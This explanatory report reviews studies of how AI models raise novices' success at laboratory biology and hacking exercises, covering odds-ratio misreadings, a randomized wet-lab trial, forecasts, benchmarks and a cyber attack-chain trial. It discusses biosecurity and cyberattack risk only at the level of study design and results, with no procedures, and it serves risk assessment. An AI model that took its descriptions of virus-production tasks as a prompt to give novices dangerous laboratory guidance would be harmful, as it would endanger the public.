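Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* reported that AI makes a non-expert "almost five times more likely" to write a feasible protocol. But AISI's figure is an odds ratio, which can differ greatly from a ratio of probabilities.

The *odds* of success are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. If 20 people in 100 succeed, the probability is 20%, but the odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying those odds by 4.7 gives 1.175, which corresponds to about 54 successes in 100. People with AI would then be 2.7 times as likely to succeed, well short of five. In general, if *p* is the success rate without AI and OR is the odds ratio,

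Risk ratio = OR / (1 − *p* + *p* × OR)

For an odds ratio of 4.7, this gives:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate with AI | Risk ratio | Extra successes per 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.5% | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| 5% | 19.8% | 4.0 | 14.8 |
| 20% | 54.0% | 2.7 | 34.0 |
| 50% | 82.5% | 1.6 | 32.5 |

*Potential Misinterpretation of Treatment Effects Due to Use of Odds Ratios* notes that odds ratios and risk ratios are close when success is rare, below about 10%, and move apart as it becomes more common. In a trial with 68 medical students, reported in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, students with AI picked the right diagnosis 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without it. The reported odds ratio is 7.0, but the students with AI were only 2.4 times as likely to be right. According to *Relative Measures of Association for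 Binary Outcomes*, journalists and other readers tend to read odds ratios as risk ratios even when researchers choose their words carefully.

AISI gives the odds ratio without the two success rates, so we can't tell which row of the table applies. Transformer's "five times" is nearly right if almost nobody succeeded without AI, which is quite possible for non-experts writing about virology. But AI would then have added the fewest successful people. If a fifth of the control group succeeded, "five times" would be badly wrong, yet AI would have enabled another third of participants to write a feasible protocol.

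Zhang and colleagues' headline figure, "4.16 times as accurate", also seems to be an odds ratio presented as a ratio of accuracies. They call the interval around it an odds-ratio interval, and accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is roughly three and a half times. The figure therefore probably overstates the gain, but only slightly, because the success rates are low.

### What a good document says about the finished experiment

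A feasible protocol is a milestone, since a novice who cannot get one is unlikely to finish. The question sets are further from a finished product because they test separate pieces of knowledge, and a right answer does not show that a person would know when to use it. Novices' answers also showed misplaced confidence, which could carry over into a real project. Novices with AI who said they were 100% confident scored only about 45% on average, compared with about 35% in the control group, so AI improved people's judgment somewhat. Even so, a novice with several wrong answers in a plan may feel sure of all of them and have little idea where to look when the experiment fails.

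The protocol scores also don't measure the ability to deal with failure. Pencharz and colleagues say it is unclear whether those scores predict how much a model helps in a laboratory, because writing a plan involves no trial and error. The available laboratory results are mixed. AISI says that novices with AI could succeed at hard wet-lab tasks in its internal studies, while Hong and colleagues found no significant effect of AI on end-to-end success.

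*From Protocol to Pipette* (2026) compares Hong and colleagues' trial with Zhang and colleagues' study and concludes that AI is lowering the intellectual barriers to dangerous biology faster than the physical ones. This is probably correct, but the two studies used different participants and tasks, and one scored individual answers while the other required people to complete several laboratory tasks. Some of the gap between their results may come from these differences rather than from the difficulty of working by hand.

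## An eight-week laboratory trial with 153 novices

In the largest published trial of novices doing hands-on biology work, only nine of the 153 participants completed the three tasks that made up the main test. Four of the nine had AI and five had only the internet. Yet participants with AI tended to get further before they stopped.

### How the trial worked

Hong and colleagues ran the trial from June to August 2025 at Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. They advertised in the Boston area for adults with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the main laboratory techniques. Four in five recruits were undergraduates, and many had some background in biology but were new to laboratory work.

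Participants also did well on a test of nonverbal reasoning, averaging about 115 against a norm of 100. People with higher scores were more likely to succeed at cell culture, one of the trial's five tasks, so a lower-scoring group might have done worse. Reported laboratory experience made no visible difference, perhaps because hardly anyone had much.

Everyone took a four-hour course in using AI. An independent statistician then assigned 77 people at random to work with AI and the internet, and 76 to work with the internet alone. Both groups had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

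The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 once they came out. These models ran without the filters companies add to block dangerous requests, so refusals probably explain little of the result. The researchers blocked AI websites and AI search summaries for the internet group, on both the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported using AI at least once, but excluding them did not change any conclusion.

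The researchers gave participants a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no instructions and no training except in safety. Participants had to find a method, learn to use the equipment and choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could not message anyone for help, and the rules barred them from studying the topics between sessions, but they could attempt each task as many times as they liked.

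The five tasks were micropipetting, cell culture, molecular cloning, virus production and RNA quantification. Cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production represent the core work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. Success at all three was the primary endpoint. For safety, the researchers used low-risk materials that were unrelated across tasks.

Participants knew which group they were in, but the staff who assessed their work did not. They submitted samples under code names, and two coordinators with no role in the assessment collected the samples and mixed those from the two groups. This kept the assessors' expectations about AI from influencing the results.

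### Who finished

Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) and five of the 76 without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The risk ratio is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the data are compatible with AI cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or raising it to about 2.6 times the rate without AI.

Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* acknowledges that with so few finishers, one or two lucky people could change the result. Two more finishers in the AI group would have put that group ahead. The low numbers also left the trial with much less statistical power than planned. The trial is still good evidence against a very large effect. If AI had raised the finishing rate to 27%, for example, about 21 people with AI would have finished instead of four.

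The table shows how many people succeeded at each task. The counts for individual tasks follow from the published rates.

| Task | Internet only (76 people) | With AI (77 people) | Risk ratio (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micropipetting | 59 (78%) | 63 (82%) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) |
| Cell culture | 42 (55%) | 53 (69%) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) |
| Molecular cloning | 14 (18%) | 12 (16%) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) |
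| Virus production | 9 (12%) | 14 (18%) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) |
| RNA quantification | 5 (7%) | 8 (10%) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) |
| All three core tasks | 5 (6.6%) | 4 (5.2%) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) |

About half of the participants passed cell culture, most passed micropipetting, and fewer than one in five passed each of the remaining tasks. Active Site suggests that individual tasks allow a clearer comparison because about half of the participants succeed at them, but that reason applies only to cell culture.

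Cell culture is also where AI most clearly seems to have helped. The success rate was 68.8% with AI and 55.3% without it, with a P value of 0.059, just above the usual cutoff of 0.05. Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 51 of 64 succeeded with AI (79.7%) and 40 of 64 without it (62.5%), a statistically significant difference (P = 0.025).

Hong and colleagues used one-sided tests, which can detect only a benefit from AI. Two-sided tests, which can also detect harm, would roughly double these P values. The researchers also tested each task separately without correcting for the number of tests. Participants decided whether to keep attending after they knew which group they were in, so the comparison among the 128 regular attenders is no longer fully randomized. However, similar numbers fell short of the attendance requirement in each group, 13 with AI and 12 without.

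People with AI also succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner on average, in a calculation that accounts for those who never succeeded. They typically needed three attempts instead of four. AI probably helped with this task, though the evidence is weaker than the 0.025 alone would suggest.

Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model, an analysis they had not planned before the trial. They estimate that people with AI are 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval (the equivalent of a confidence interval for this type of model) of 0.74 to 2.62. According to the model, there is about an 85% chance that AI helps at all.

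For the three core tasks together, the same model gives a risk ratio of 1.32, even though fewer people finished all three with AI than without it. The model can differ from the raw counts because it uses results from the other tasks to adjust an estimate that would otherwise depend on nine people. This is reasonable if AI's effects on the tasks are related. But if AI helps with cell culture and not with cloning, the pooled figure could overstate how much AI helps people finish.

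### Getting further without finishing more often

To measure partial progress, the researchers divided every task except micropipetting into steps, 22 in all, from starting the task to completing it. A larger share of the AI group than of the comparison group reached each step except the last one in molecular cloning.

The 22 comparisons are weaker evidence than they seem because the steps within each task are not independent. Anyone who completes a task has also passed its earlier steps, so a group that leads early will often stay ahead. The evidence is closer to four comparisons, one for each task, and even those four involve the same people. In the researchers' models, the probability that AI helped people get further was between 81% and 96%, depending on the task, so a benefit is likely but not certain.

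In molecular cloning, more people reached the milestone with AI than without it, but fewer fully succeeded. The milestone required one of two products and allowed small errors, while full success required both products without errors. With AI, 22 people reached the milestone and 12 of them (55%) went on to succeed. Without AI, 18 reached it and 14 of them (78%) succeeded.

AI may have helped weaker participants reach the milestone, after which they got stuck, or it may have been less useful for the last part of the task. The numbers are also small enough that chance could explain the difference. A study that stopped at the milestone would have reported a small benefit from AI, but the final count was slightly higher in the internet group.

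The primary endpoint was also demanding because the same person had to succeed at every task. Participants had to succeed at cell culture before they could try virus production, so those who finished were the people who succeeded at both molecular cloning and virus production. In the AI group, 12 people succeeded at cloning and 14 at virus production, but only four did both. In the internet group, 14 succeeded at cloning and nine at virus production, and five did both.

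With AI, 22 people succeeded at one or both of these hard tasks, compared with 18 without it. The AI group had more successes, but they were spread across more people. For someone working alone, only the number who did both matters. The results for single tasks may be a better guide to what a team could do.

Participants could pass the final test without reaching every milestone. Ten people in each group reached the virus production milestone, but 14 people with AI passed the final test. The milestone measured a different property of the samples, and the researchers lowered the final test's threshold after the trial but before they learned who was in which group.

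### What forecasters expected

The low finishing rates surprised most of those who had tried to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to forecast the result. The median forecast among these 77 people was that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. The trial's designers had expected even higher rates.

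Superforecasters came closest, with medians of 8% without AI and 16% with it. Virologists were furthest off, at 30% and 40%. But the virologists' medians imply that AI would raise the success rate by only a third, while the superforecasters' imply a doubling. The virologists' main mistake was to overestimate how many novices could do the work, with or without AI. People who perform a technique routinely may forget how hard it was to learn, although with 17 virologists the difference between the groups could also be due to chance.

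Three months later, 65 of the forecasters saw the results and could revise their estimates of the probability of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause $1 trillion in damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimates, 30 left them unchanged and nine raised them. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. A small revision seems right, because the definition of a human-caused outbreak includes laboratory accidents and the trial tested only what novices could do alone with the AI models of 2025.

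The forecasters also predicted the results of repeating the trial with newer models. Their median forecast for the AI group was 7% in 2026 and 11% in 2030. These forecasts assume slow improvement and may be too low, because Rodriguez and colleagues later found in the chat records that wrong advice from the models was part of the problem. Parry and colleagues themselves note that AI scores on written tests have been rising faster than most forecasters expected.

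The forecasters said they would put the risk of an outbreak at 0.7% if a later trial found that 25% of people succeeded with AI and 5% without it. They evidently consider the trial relevant to the danger but expect a fivefold increase in novices' success to raise the overall risk much less than fivefold.

### Less confidence in AI, and more in video

Between week 2 and week 8, people with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while belief that AI would have helped grew in the internet group.

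Hong and colleagues attribute this to limitations of the AI models, because both groups reported similar effort and frustration with the work. That is plausible, but the AI group was judging a tool it had used for weeks, while the internet group had to imagine what AI might have done for them, and people who are struggling without AI can easily blame the lack of it.

When asked what had helped, both groups named YouTube most often. Participants in the AI group named it more often than any single AI model, even though they sent the models an average of 23 messages a day and spent more time with them than on any one website. The researchers suggest that some laboratory skills, such as keeping samples free of contamination or judging by eye whether cells are healthy, are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text.

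The comparison is a little unfair to AI, because participants could divide their votes among ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, while YouTube had no close rival. AI as a whole may have done better than any one model. But people with some of the best AI models of the time still watched videos and valued them. A novice with a chatbot also has the rest of the internet, and the chatbot can help partly by pointing them to the right video.

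A lack of hands-on skill does not fully explain why people failed. More than half of the internet group succeeded at cell culture, which experts had expected to be difficult because it depends heavily on skills learned by practice. But most people in both groups failed at molecular cloning, where choosing the right components is a large part of the work.

### What the trial left out

The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to join the tasks into one workflow. Someone who failed at molecular cloning could still attempt virus production with materials from the researchers. In a real project, each stage would depend on the person's own results from the previous one, and a hidden fault could ruin later work.

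Some of the tasks were also easier than their real counterparts. Hong and colleagues simplified the cloning, and the virus that participants produced is simpler to make than influenza, according to Active Site. The nine finishers completed three separate tasks in a well-stocked laboratory, which does not show that they could have completed a whole project on their own.

Other conditions made the trial harder than real life. Participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask anyone for help, while a determined person could spend much longer or consult someone with experience. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results as a worst-case estimate, partly because people and tools will get better at getting useful help from AI.

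These differences affect the finishing rate and the uplift separately. Having to set up a laboratory would probably lower the finishing rate in both groups, but it could increase the benefit of AI if AI is good at planning purchases, or reduce it if people get stuck on problems AI cannot fix. The trial provides no evidence on this. Righetti, one of its co-authors, writes in the essay for METR that researchers do not yet know whether such trials overestimate or underestimate AI's real-world effects.

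Repeating the trial is practical but slow. The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year of work, and AI companies released four new leading models while it was running. Righetti argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such studies, and proposes two large trials a year to check the quicker tests that companies use for each new model.

### Ten people at Los Alamos

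Researchers at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research center, ran a much smaller trial of the same kind. They recruited ten employees with no laboratory experience and assigned five to use the internet alone and five to also use ChatGPT, running OpenAI's o1 model. The task was to get bacteria to produce a protein, which took about three days. People who failed could try once more.

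The results appear in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which lists every participant's attempts:

| Result | Internet only | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Passed all three days on the first attempt | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Passed all three days within two attempts | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Laboratory test confirmed the final product | 2 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

The risk ratio is 3 on the first attempt, about 1.3 after two attempts and 1.5 for the confirmed product. All three favor AI, but five people per group are far too few to show a benefit. If AI made no difference and the same five people would have had a confirmed product in either group, random assignment would still have put at least three of them in the ChatGPT group half of the time.

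Two people, one in each group, passed the daily checks on all three days but had no detectable product at the end. The checks were reasonable signs of progress, but only the final test could show whether the work had succeeded.

An expert helped participants continue when they were stuck. This helped show where people had trouble, but the pilot therefore did not measure how many novices could finish alone. The help may also have hidden some of AI's benefit, because four people in the internet group needed a second attempt, compared with only two in the ChatGPT group. The help, the shorter task and the supplied materials probably account for much of the gap between the pilot's success rates and the 6% in the larger trial.

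AI also got in the way during the pilot. In early test runs, the researchers used a version of ChatGPT that could talk and watch through a camera. Volunteers found it distracting, and it repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment did not have. A beginner who does not know the equipment may spend a while looking for such a button. The text-based o1 model seemed to avoid this problem, but its answers were so long that reading them slowed people down.

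### Whether heavier AI users do better

AISI is more positive about AI's value in the laboratory. It reports that novices with AI can succeed at hard wet-lab tasks, and that in its internal experiments, those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. It does not give the number of participants, their success rates or the results of a comparison group.

Active Site's results are compatible with some novices succeeding with AI, since some people in its trial succeeded at every task with AI and some succeeded without it. AISI's finding about heavier users is harder to reconcile with the larger trial.

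Participants' use of AI ranged from almost none to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Hong and colleagues found no statistically significant link between tokens used per session and success at cell culture, and they conclude that people who used AI more did not perform better.

Their numbers do not support such a firm conclusion. The odds of success were 1.39 times as high for each standard deviation of additional use, with a confidence interval from 0.71 to 2.73. A standard deviation measures how much people typically differ from the average. The best estimate is that heavier users did somewhat better, as AISI found, but the interval is wide enough that they may have done worse. The analysis covers only cell culture, because too few people succeeded at the harder tasks. AI use might matter more on those tasks, where people have more problems to solve.

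Sending photographs to the models had no visible effect either (odds ratio 0.95, interval 0.59 to 1.52). Photographs could help with problems a beginner cannot describe. Righetti notes that 40% of participants never uploaded an image, and lists this as a sign that people may not have got the most out of AI. The true share may be lower, because the researchers could count uploads to ChatGPT and Gemini but not to Claude.

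Even a clear link between AI use and success would be hard to interpret. Diligent people may ask more questions and also work more carefully, which would make AI look more useful than it is. People who are stuck may ask more questions too, which would make AI look less useful than it is. Both patterns could occur in the same study, and their balance could differ between AISI's tasks and Active Site's.

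Researchers could separate these explanations by randomly assigning some people with AI to receive much more training in how to use it. Hong and colleagues recommend more training in future trials, since four hours at the start may not have been enough. If the group with more training used AI more and succeeded more often, that would be much better evidence that poor use of the models had held people back.

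## What the laboratory trial's records show about where people failed

Only 12 of the 77 people with AI in the laboratory trial succeeded at molecular cloning, one of its three core tasks. A later reading of chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks found that about half of the people who tried it had used the wrong components or the wrong method. From the published counts, nearly all of them had seemed to choose the right materials but lack the manual skill to use them.

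Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and the research organization RAND, published this reanalysis in November 2026. Righetti had noted in the essay for METR that finding where a model gave wrong advice means going through hundreds of pages of records. Rodriguez and colleagues made this manageable by focusing on one decision. Before starting the manual work, participants had to pick the right components for two products from a list of 17 and choose a method for joining them.

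Nobody could succeed at the task without getting this decision right. It takes no manual skill, so the researchers expected that a model with enough information would answer correctly. They could also check the outcome fairly easily, because participants wrote down what they used.

### Asking for the right materials

In the original count, 60 of the 77 people requested materials, and 56 of those 60 requested the correct ones. If those 56 people had what they needed and only 12 made both products, almost four in five of them failed at the manual work.

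But many of the 56 had asked for several components, only some of which were correct. A person who is unsure can request much of the list and will probably receive the right items without knowing which they are. Using requests to measure choices therefore overstates how many people could identify the correct components.

Rodriguez and colleagues instead looked up what each person had used in their last attempt before giving up or running out of time. They found that 27 people had used a wrong combination. Four of them had already been caught in the original count, and the other 23 were among the 56 people who had passed it. Another four people had the right components but joined them with an unsuitable method. The remaining 29 could have succeeded if they did the manual work well.

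| Stage | Original count | Stage success rate | Recount | Stage success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requested any materials | 60 of 77 | 78% | 60 of 77 | 78% |
| Chose the right components | 56 of 60 | 93% | 33 of 60 | 55% |
| Also used a suitable method | – | – | 29 of 33 | 88% |
| Made both products | 12 of 56 | 21% | 12 of 29 | 41% |

Both versions give the same end-to-end success rate of about 16%, because the same number of people succeeded. They differ in where the other 65 people stopped. In both, 17 never requested materials. In the original count, four chose wrongly and 44 failed at the manual work. In the recount, 31 had the wrong components or method and 17 failed at the manual work.

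### How much of the blame moves

The recount shifts much of the blame from people's manual work to their choices, but manual work still has the lowest success rate of the four stages. The two choices together stopped 31 of 60 people (52%), and the manual work then stopped 17 of the remaining 29 (59%). More people failed at the choices partly because the choices came first.

Removing either barrier would have at least doubled the number of successes, so the two were of similar size. If all 60 people had chosen correctly and 41% of them had then succeeded, about 25 would have made both products. If the choices had stayed the same and everyone's manual work had been perfect, 29 would have made both.

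The first of these estimates is optimistic. Rodriguez and colleagues note that nobody can know whether the 31 people who chose wrongly would have failed at the manual work anyway, and they say only that its success rate "could be as high as 41%". If all 31 would have failed, the rate for the whole group would be 12 in 60, or 20%, almost exactly what the original count implied. People who choose well may also tend to work carefully, which would put the true rate between 20% and 41%. Even for those who chose correctly, the 41% is imprecise because it is based on only 29 people, and its 95% confidence interval is roughly 26% to 59%.

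In the AI group, 22 people reached the cloning milestone, which required some manual skill. This provides a partial check that doesn't depend on anyone's reading of the notebooks. These people were 37% of those who requested materials, and a few of the others may have had the skill but used it on the wrong components. Full success was harder than the milestone, so this doesn't confirm the 41%, but it does suggest that basic manual ability was more common than it seemed from the original 21%.

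Counting only the last attempt can misclassify why people failed. Someone who began with the right components, made a mistake by hand and then switched to the wrong ones appears in the recount as having chosen wrongly. Switching is a natural mistake for a beginner, because a failed product rarely makes clear whether the plan or the execution was at fault. Someone who spent seven weeks on the wrong components and found the right ones in the eighth appears as having failed at the manual work, when the real problem was time. A count of everyone who had ever used a correct combination would show how much this affects the recount.

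### Whether the AI was at fault

Rodriguez and colleagues found frequent incorrect advice in the transcripts, which connects the participants' wrong choices to the models. The choices alone would not show this, because a participant can also choose wrongly by ignoring good advice, misreading it or never asking for it.

Hong and colleagues noticed that their participants got usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture, but that the models often recommended the wrong materials for cloning. This fits the trial's success rates for the two tasks.

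People with AI also submitted their first request for materials sooner than the internet group, but the two groups requested the correct materials about equally often. However, requests turned out to be a poor guide to what people used, so a recount based on the materials each group used could make AI look better or worse.

The 77 people in the recount all had AI, so the counts cannot show that the models' advice was worse than what people found by searching. In the internet group, 14 of 76 people succeeded at cloning, which differs from the AI group by two people. Bad advice is a good explanation for why AI did not raise the success rate, but there is little reason to think AI lowered it.

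Models that outscore experts on written tests can still advise beginners badly. Hong and colleagues suggest that the tests overstate the models' ability because experts write the questions in precise technical language. A beginner may leave out the information that decides the answer, and may then fail to notice that the reply is wrong or incomplete. The reanalysis supports the explanation about beginners' prompts, because the models of mid-2025 handled poorly written prompts much less well than those of 2026 do.

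SecureBio had taken a position on the underlying question nine days before the reanalysis appeared. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argued that biosecurity professionals rely too much on novices' lack of laboratory experience. Mak also co-wrote the reanalysis. Deciding from a beginner's notebook what went into the last attempt must sometimes take judgment, so a recount by people with no stake in the answer would be useful, though SecureBio's earlier position doesn't make the counts wrong.

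### Better advice from 2026 models

Rodriguez and colleagues also compared the advice of mid-2025 models with that of 2026 models, and report that the newer models no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. A 2026 model recommended the right components and method where a 2025 model had recommended the wrong ones. The newer models also gave good advice more reliably when the prompt was poor.

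The second improvement may matter more for novices. A model that can work out what a confused person is trying to ask reduces the need for the extra training that Hong and colleagues recommended. It also narrows the gap between the help a novice gets and the help an expert could get from the same model.

*Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) also reports progress on harder questions. Many test questions no longer distinguish one model from another, and recent gains are concentrated in the difficult questions that researchers think are most relevant to real-world risks.

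All of this tests only the quality of the advice. Nobody tried the better answers in a laboratory, and a participant could still misunderstand them, distrust them or carry them out badly. Rodriguez and colleagues conclude only that future trials with more advanced models could find greater uplift, which seems right.

Judging by the trial's counts, perfect advice on components and method might have enabled up to about 25 of the 77 people in the AI group (32%) to succeed at cloning, twice as many as did. The effect on the primary endpoint, completing all three core tasks, would have been more limited. That also required virus production, at which only 14 people (18%) succeeded, so no more than 14 could have completed all three tasks even if everyone had succeeded at cloning.

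That would still have been far more than the four who did, and about 2.8 times the internet group's rate. But this is the upper limit only for gains from better advice on cloning. Better models might also help with virus production, or get some of the 17 people who never requested materials to start. Some of them may have stopped coming, though, and no model could change that.

### Reading results and choosing what to do next

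Choosing components from a list suits an AI model unusually well, because all the necessary information is available as text and there is a definite right answer. A person whose first attempt has failed, however, has to work out what went wrong from a blurry image or an odd reading, and then decide what to try. Two benchmarks from autumn 2026 measure how well models do this kind of troubleshooting without a novice involved.

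OpenAI built BioBasicsBench because existing tests rely on charts and images that scientists selected for publication, whereas everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and conflicting observations. The benchmark consists of 100 routine tasks with raw experimental data, according to OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science*. The Chinese technology outlet DeepTech reports in *AI科学家的最后一关* (2026) that GPT-6 Astra earned 66.7% of the available points, compared with 43.8% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

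That is a large gain, but OpenAI cautions that a higher score does not mean a model can make reliable judgments in a laboratory. In one task, GPT-6 Astra correctly told two patterns in an image apart but matched them to the wrong experiments, so it picked the wrong sample. In another, it missed some bacterial colonies on a plate and counted blank spots as colonies, so its total was about 12% too high. A beginner relying on the model's answer in the first task would have continued with the wrong sample and probably discovered the mistake much later, if at all.

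The second benchmark, *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), tests whether AI agents can decide which experiment to run next. It is unrelated to LAB-Bench, the older question set that Zhang and colleagues gave to novices. LabBench contains 20 tasks from the records of real drug discovery and genomics projects. In each task, the agent receives everything the laboratory knew at a certain point, but not what the laboratory decided, and must commit to a next step. Each task has 20 to 22 yes-or-no criteria based on the real decision.

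The best two agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met 40.8% and 40.5% of the criteria, and the other three met between 18% and 30%. Of the 406 criteria, 182 were not met by any agent. The agents met 47% of the criteria that involved saying what a measurement was, but 21% of those that involved choosing, committing or ranking. All five agents failed every time on 13 criteria about which experiment should come first.

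These scores are low partly because Reilly and colleagues reworked any task that an AI system solved trivially. Their company, Gamow Labs, offers to produce more such tasks for customers, so it benefits if current models look weak. The answer key records what one laboratory chose to do, and other choices may sometimes have been good too. Each agent attempted each task once.

In a follow-up test, they took five important decisions that every agent had got wrong and added one sentence to each task, pointing GPT-6 Astra to evidence it already had without giving the answer. It then got all five right. In one task, four of the five agents had designed the right experiment but ranked it second. The added sentence was "Rank first the experiment that could tell a cause from a bystander", and GPT-6 Astra's score on that task rose from 20% to 75%. In another task, it corrected the decision but its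 score rose only from 35% to 40%, so a correct decision did not always make the rest of the work correct.

Reilly and colleagues ran each hinted task only once and wrote the hints knowing the answers. Even so, the result suggests that the model had the knowledge but failed to apply it. Mid-2025 models had similar trouble with poor prompts in the trial. An experienced biologist working with the model could often supply the missing hint, but a novice usually couldn't, because writing it requires knowing which evidence matters.

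DeepTech also reports on a test in which researchers connected seven models to two automated laboratories. The models proposed recipes, machines carried them out, and sensors returned measurements for the models to act on. The work was harmless solution chemistry, such as mixing liquids to match a target color. GPT 5.5 scored 90.74 on these problems in simulation and 16.46 on the real machines.

In some runs, the researchers secretly made the machines dispense slightly wrong amounts. The models recovered in 12 of the 20 runs where this had a real effect. Gemini, which had been the best at finding recipes, recovered in none of its three. Claude retested an old recipe and correctly concluded that something had changed, but kept mixing measurements from before and after the change until the last round. Kimi noticed the same kind of inconsistency, attributed it to noise and never recovered.

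A novice's unsteady technique would pose a similar problem for a model, except that the model would have to rely on a description from someone who may not know that anything is wrong. But a novice following an established procedure faces fewer open decisions than a drug discovery team and can compare results with published ones. BioBasicsBench is therefore probably closer than LabBench to the help a novice needs, and the newest models also do better on it than on LabBench.

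## A trial of novices on multi-stage hacking exercises

Hacking takes no laboratory skill, and a computer can carry out every step. Yet in a randomized trial that began in late 2025, novices with leading AI chatbots almost never finished the harder exercises. By April 2026, an AI agent could finish each of the same exercises in less than an hour.

### How the trial worked

*Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which RAND ran for AISI from September 2025 to January 2026. The researchers gave 157 people three *attack chains*, hacking exercises with several stages that a person must pass in order. All three were "capture the flag" games, in which players break into a practice system to find hidden pieces of text.

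About half of the participants could use AI, and the control group worked without it. The models included OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.1, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants had eight hours. Those with AI used it as a chatbot, so they still had to do the work themselves.

The researchers also sorted participants into tiers by skill. Their summary compares novices with "technical participants", a tier that included people with some cybersecurity background, but doesn't define the cut-off more exactly.

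On the easiest chain, the share of novices who finished was 18 percentage points higher with AI than without it. For technical participants the difference was 5 points. Almost nobody finished the harder chains, with or without AI. The effects of AI on finishing a chain were generally not statistically significant.

The trial was probably too small to show whether AI helped on the easiest chain. Suppose half the participants were novices, about 39 with AI and 39 without, and AI raised their finishing rate from 30% to 48%. The 95% confidence interval for that 18-point gain would run from about −3 to 39 points, so the data would be consistent with no benefit or a very large one. A trial of that size would fail to detect a real 18-point gain about six times in ten.

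The near-total failure on the harder chains is more informative. If 78 people attempted a chain with AI and none finished, the true finishing rate would very likely be below 5%. The chatbots of 2025 evidently didn't help enough for most people to finish these chains.

### Whether novices gained more

Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may be a sign of "skill-levelling", in which AI helps weaker people most. Help Net Security's *What happens when AI teams compete against human hackers* reports a similar pattern from a competition between 958 human teams and 120 teams that used AI agents. The AI teams' solve rate was 3.2 times as high as the human teams' overall, but only 1.69 times as high among the top 5%. Teams were not randomly assigned to use AI, so the AI teams may have been keener or better prepared.

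In RAND's trial, the technical participants may have had less room to improve. As an invented example, if AI roughly doubled both groups' odds of finishing the easiest chain, the share of technical participants who finished might rise from 90% to 95%, while the share of novices might rise from 50% to 68%. The novices' gain would be more than three times as large in percentage points, even though AI improved both groups' odds by about the same factor.

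Among participants who finished, novices were 2.2 times faster with AI and technical participants 1.4 times faster. These differences weren't statistically significant either, and they leave out everyone who failed, which may hide part of the benefit. For example, two people might finish in four and six hours without AI, and in two and three hours with it. A third, slower person might finish only with AI, in seven hours. The average time would then fall only from five hours to four, even though AI halved the times of the first two. Hong and colleagues avoided this problem in the biology trial by including in their calculation the people who never succeeded.

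### Getting started or getting through

Novices gained most from AI on the first questions of the attack chains. Aguirre and colleagues call this *onboarding* uplift, meaning that AI gave people some mix of basic skills and motivation to continue. They contrast it with *execution* uplift, a boost to performance on all the tasks.

The difference matters because help at the start alone may barely change how many people finish. But the two are hard to tell apart by counting how many people pass each question. Suppose 1,000 people attempt a chain of four questions and, without AI, 30% of those who reach each question pass it.

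| Situation | Pass question 1 | Pass question 2 | Pass question 3 | Pass question 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 300 | 90 | 27 | 8 |
| AI raises only the first pass rate, to 45% | 450 | 135 | 41 | 12 |
| AI raises every pass rate to 45% | 450 | 203 | 91 | 41 |

In both rows with AI, the number of extra people is largest at question 1 and shrinks from there. Uplift in percentage points therefore looks strongest at the start even when AI helps equally throughout. The risk ratio distinguishes the two cases better, because it stays at 1.5 if AI helps only at the start and climbs to about 5 if it helps at every question. But with 39 novices in each group, fewer than two would be expected to pass the last question even in the bottom row, far too few to estimate a ratio.

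The models' own limits could also explain the pattern. In December 2025, AISI reported that models could increasingly pass the easiest of the first three stages in one of its simulated attacks, but that their success rates on the other two remained low. AISI tested each stage separately, so failures at early stages did not lower the scores on later ones. A chatbot that performs poorly on later stages will help most with early ones, regardless of how it affects the user's skills or motivation.

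Actual attackers seem to use AI further along. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned and found people using AI in the later, more complex stages of their operations. Many of these people may have already known how to start, and using AI at a stage does not show that they needed it there. Anthropic also chose cases it had enough detail about, so they may not be typical.

### Skill or motivation

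The trial's results do not separate the two parts of onboarding, and Aguirre and colleagues do not claim that they do. One difficulty is that participants knew whether they had AI. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 researchers with experience of uplift trials, who warned that people's expectations of AI can influence the results. Participants who expect AI to help them succeed may keep trying for longer, and those in the control group may give up sooner.

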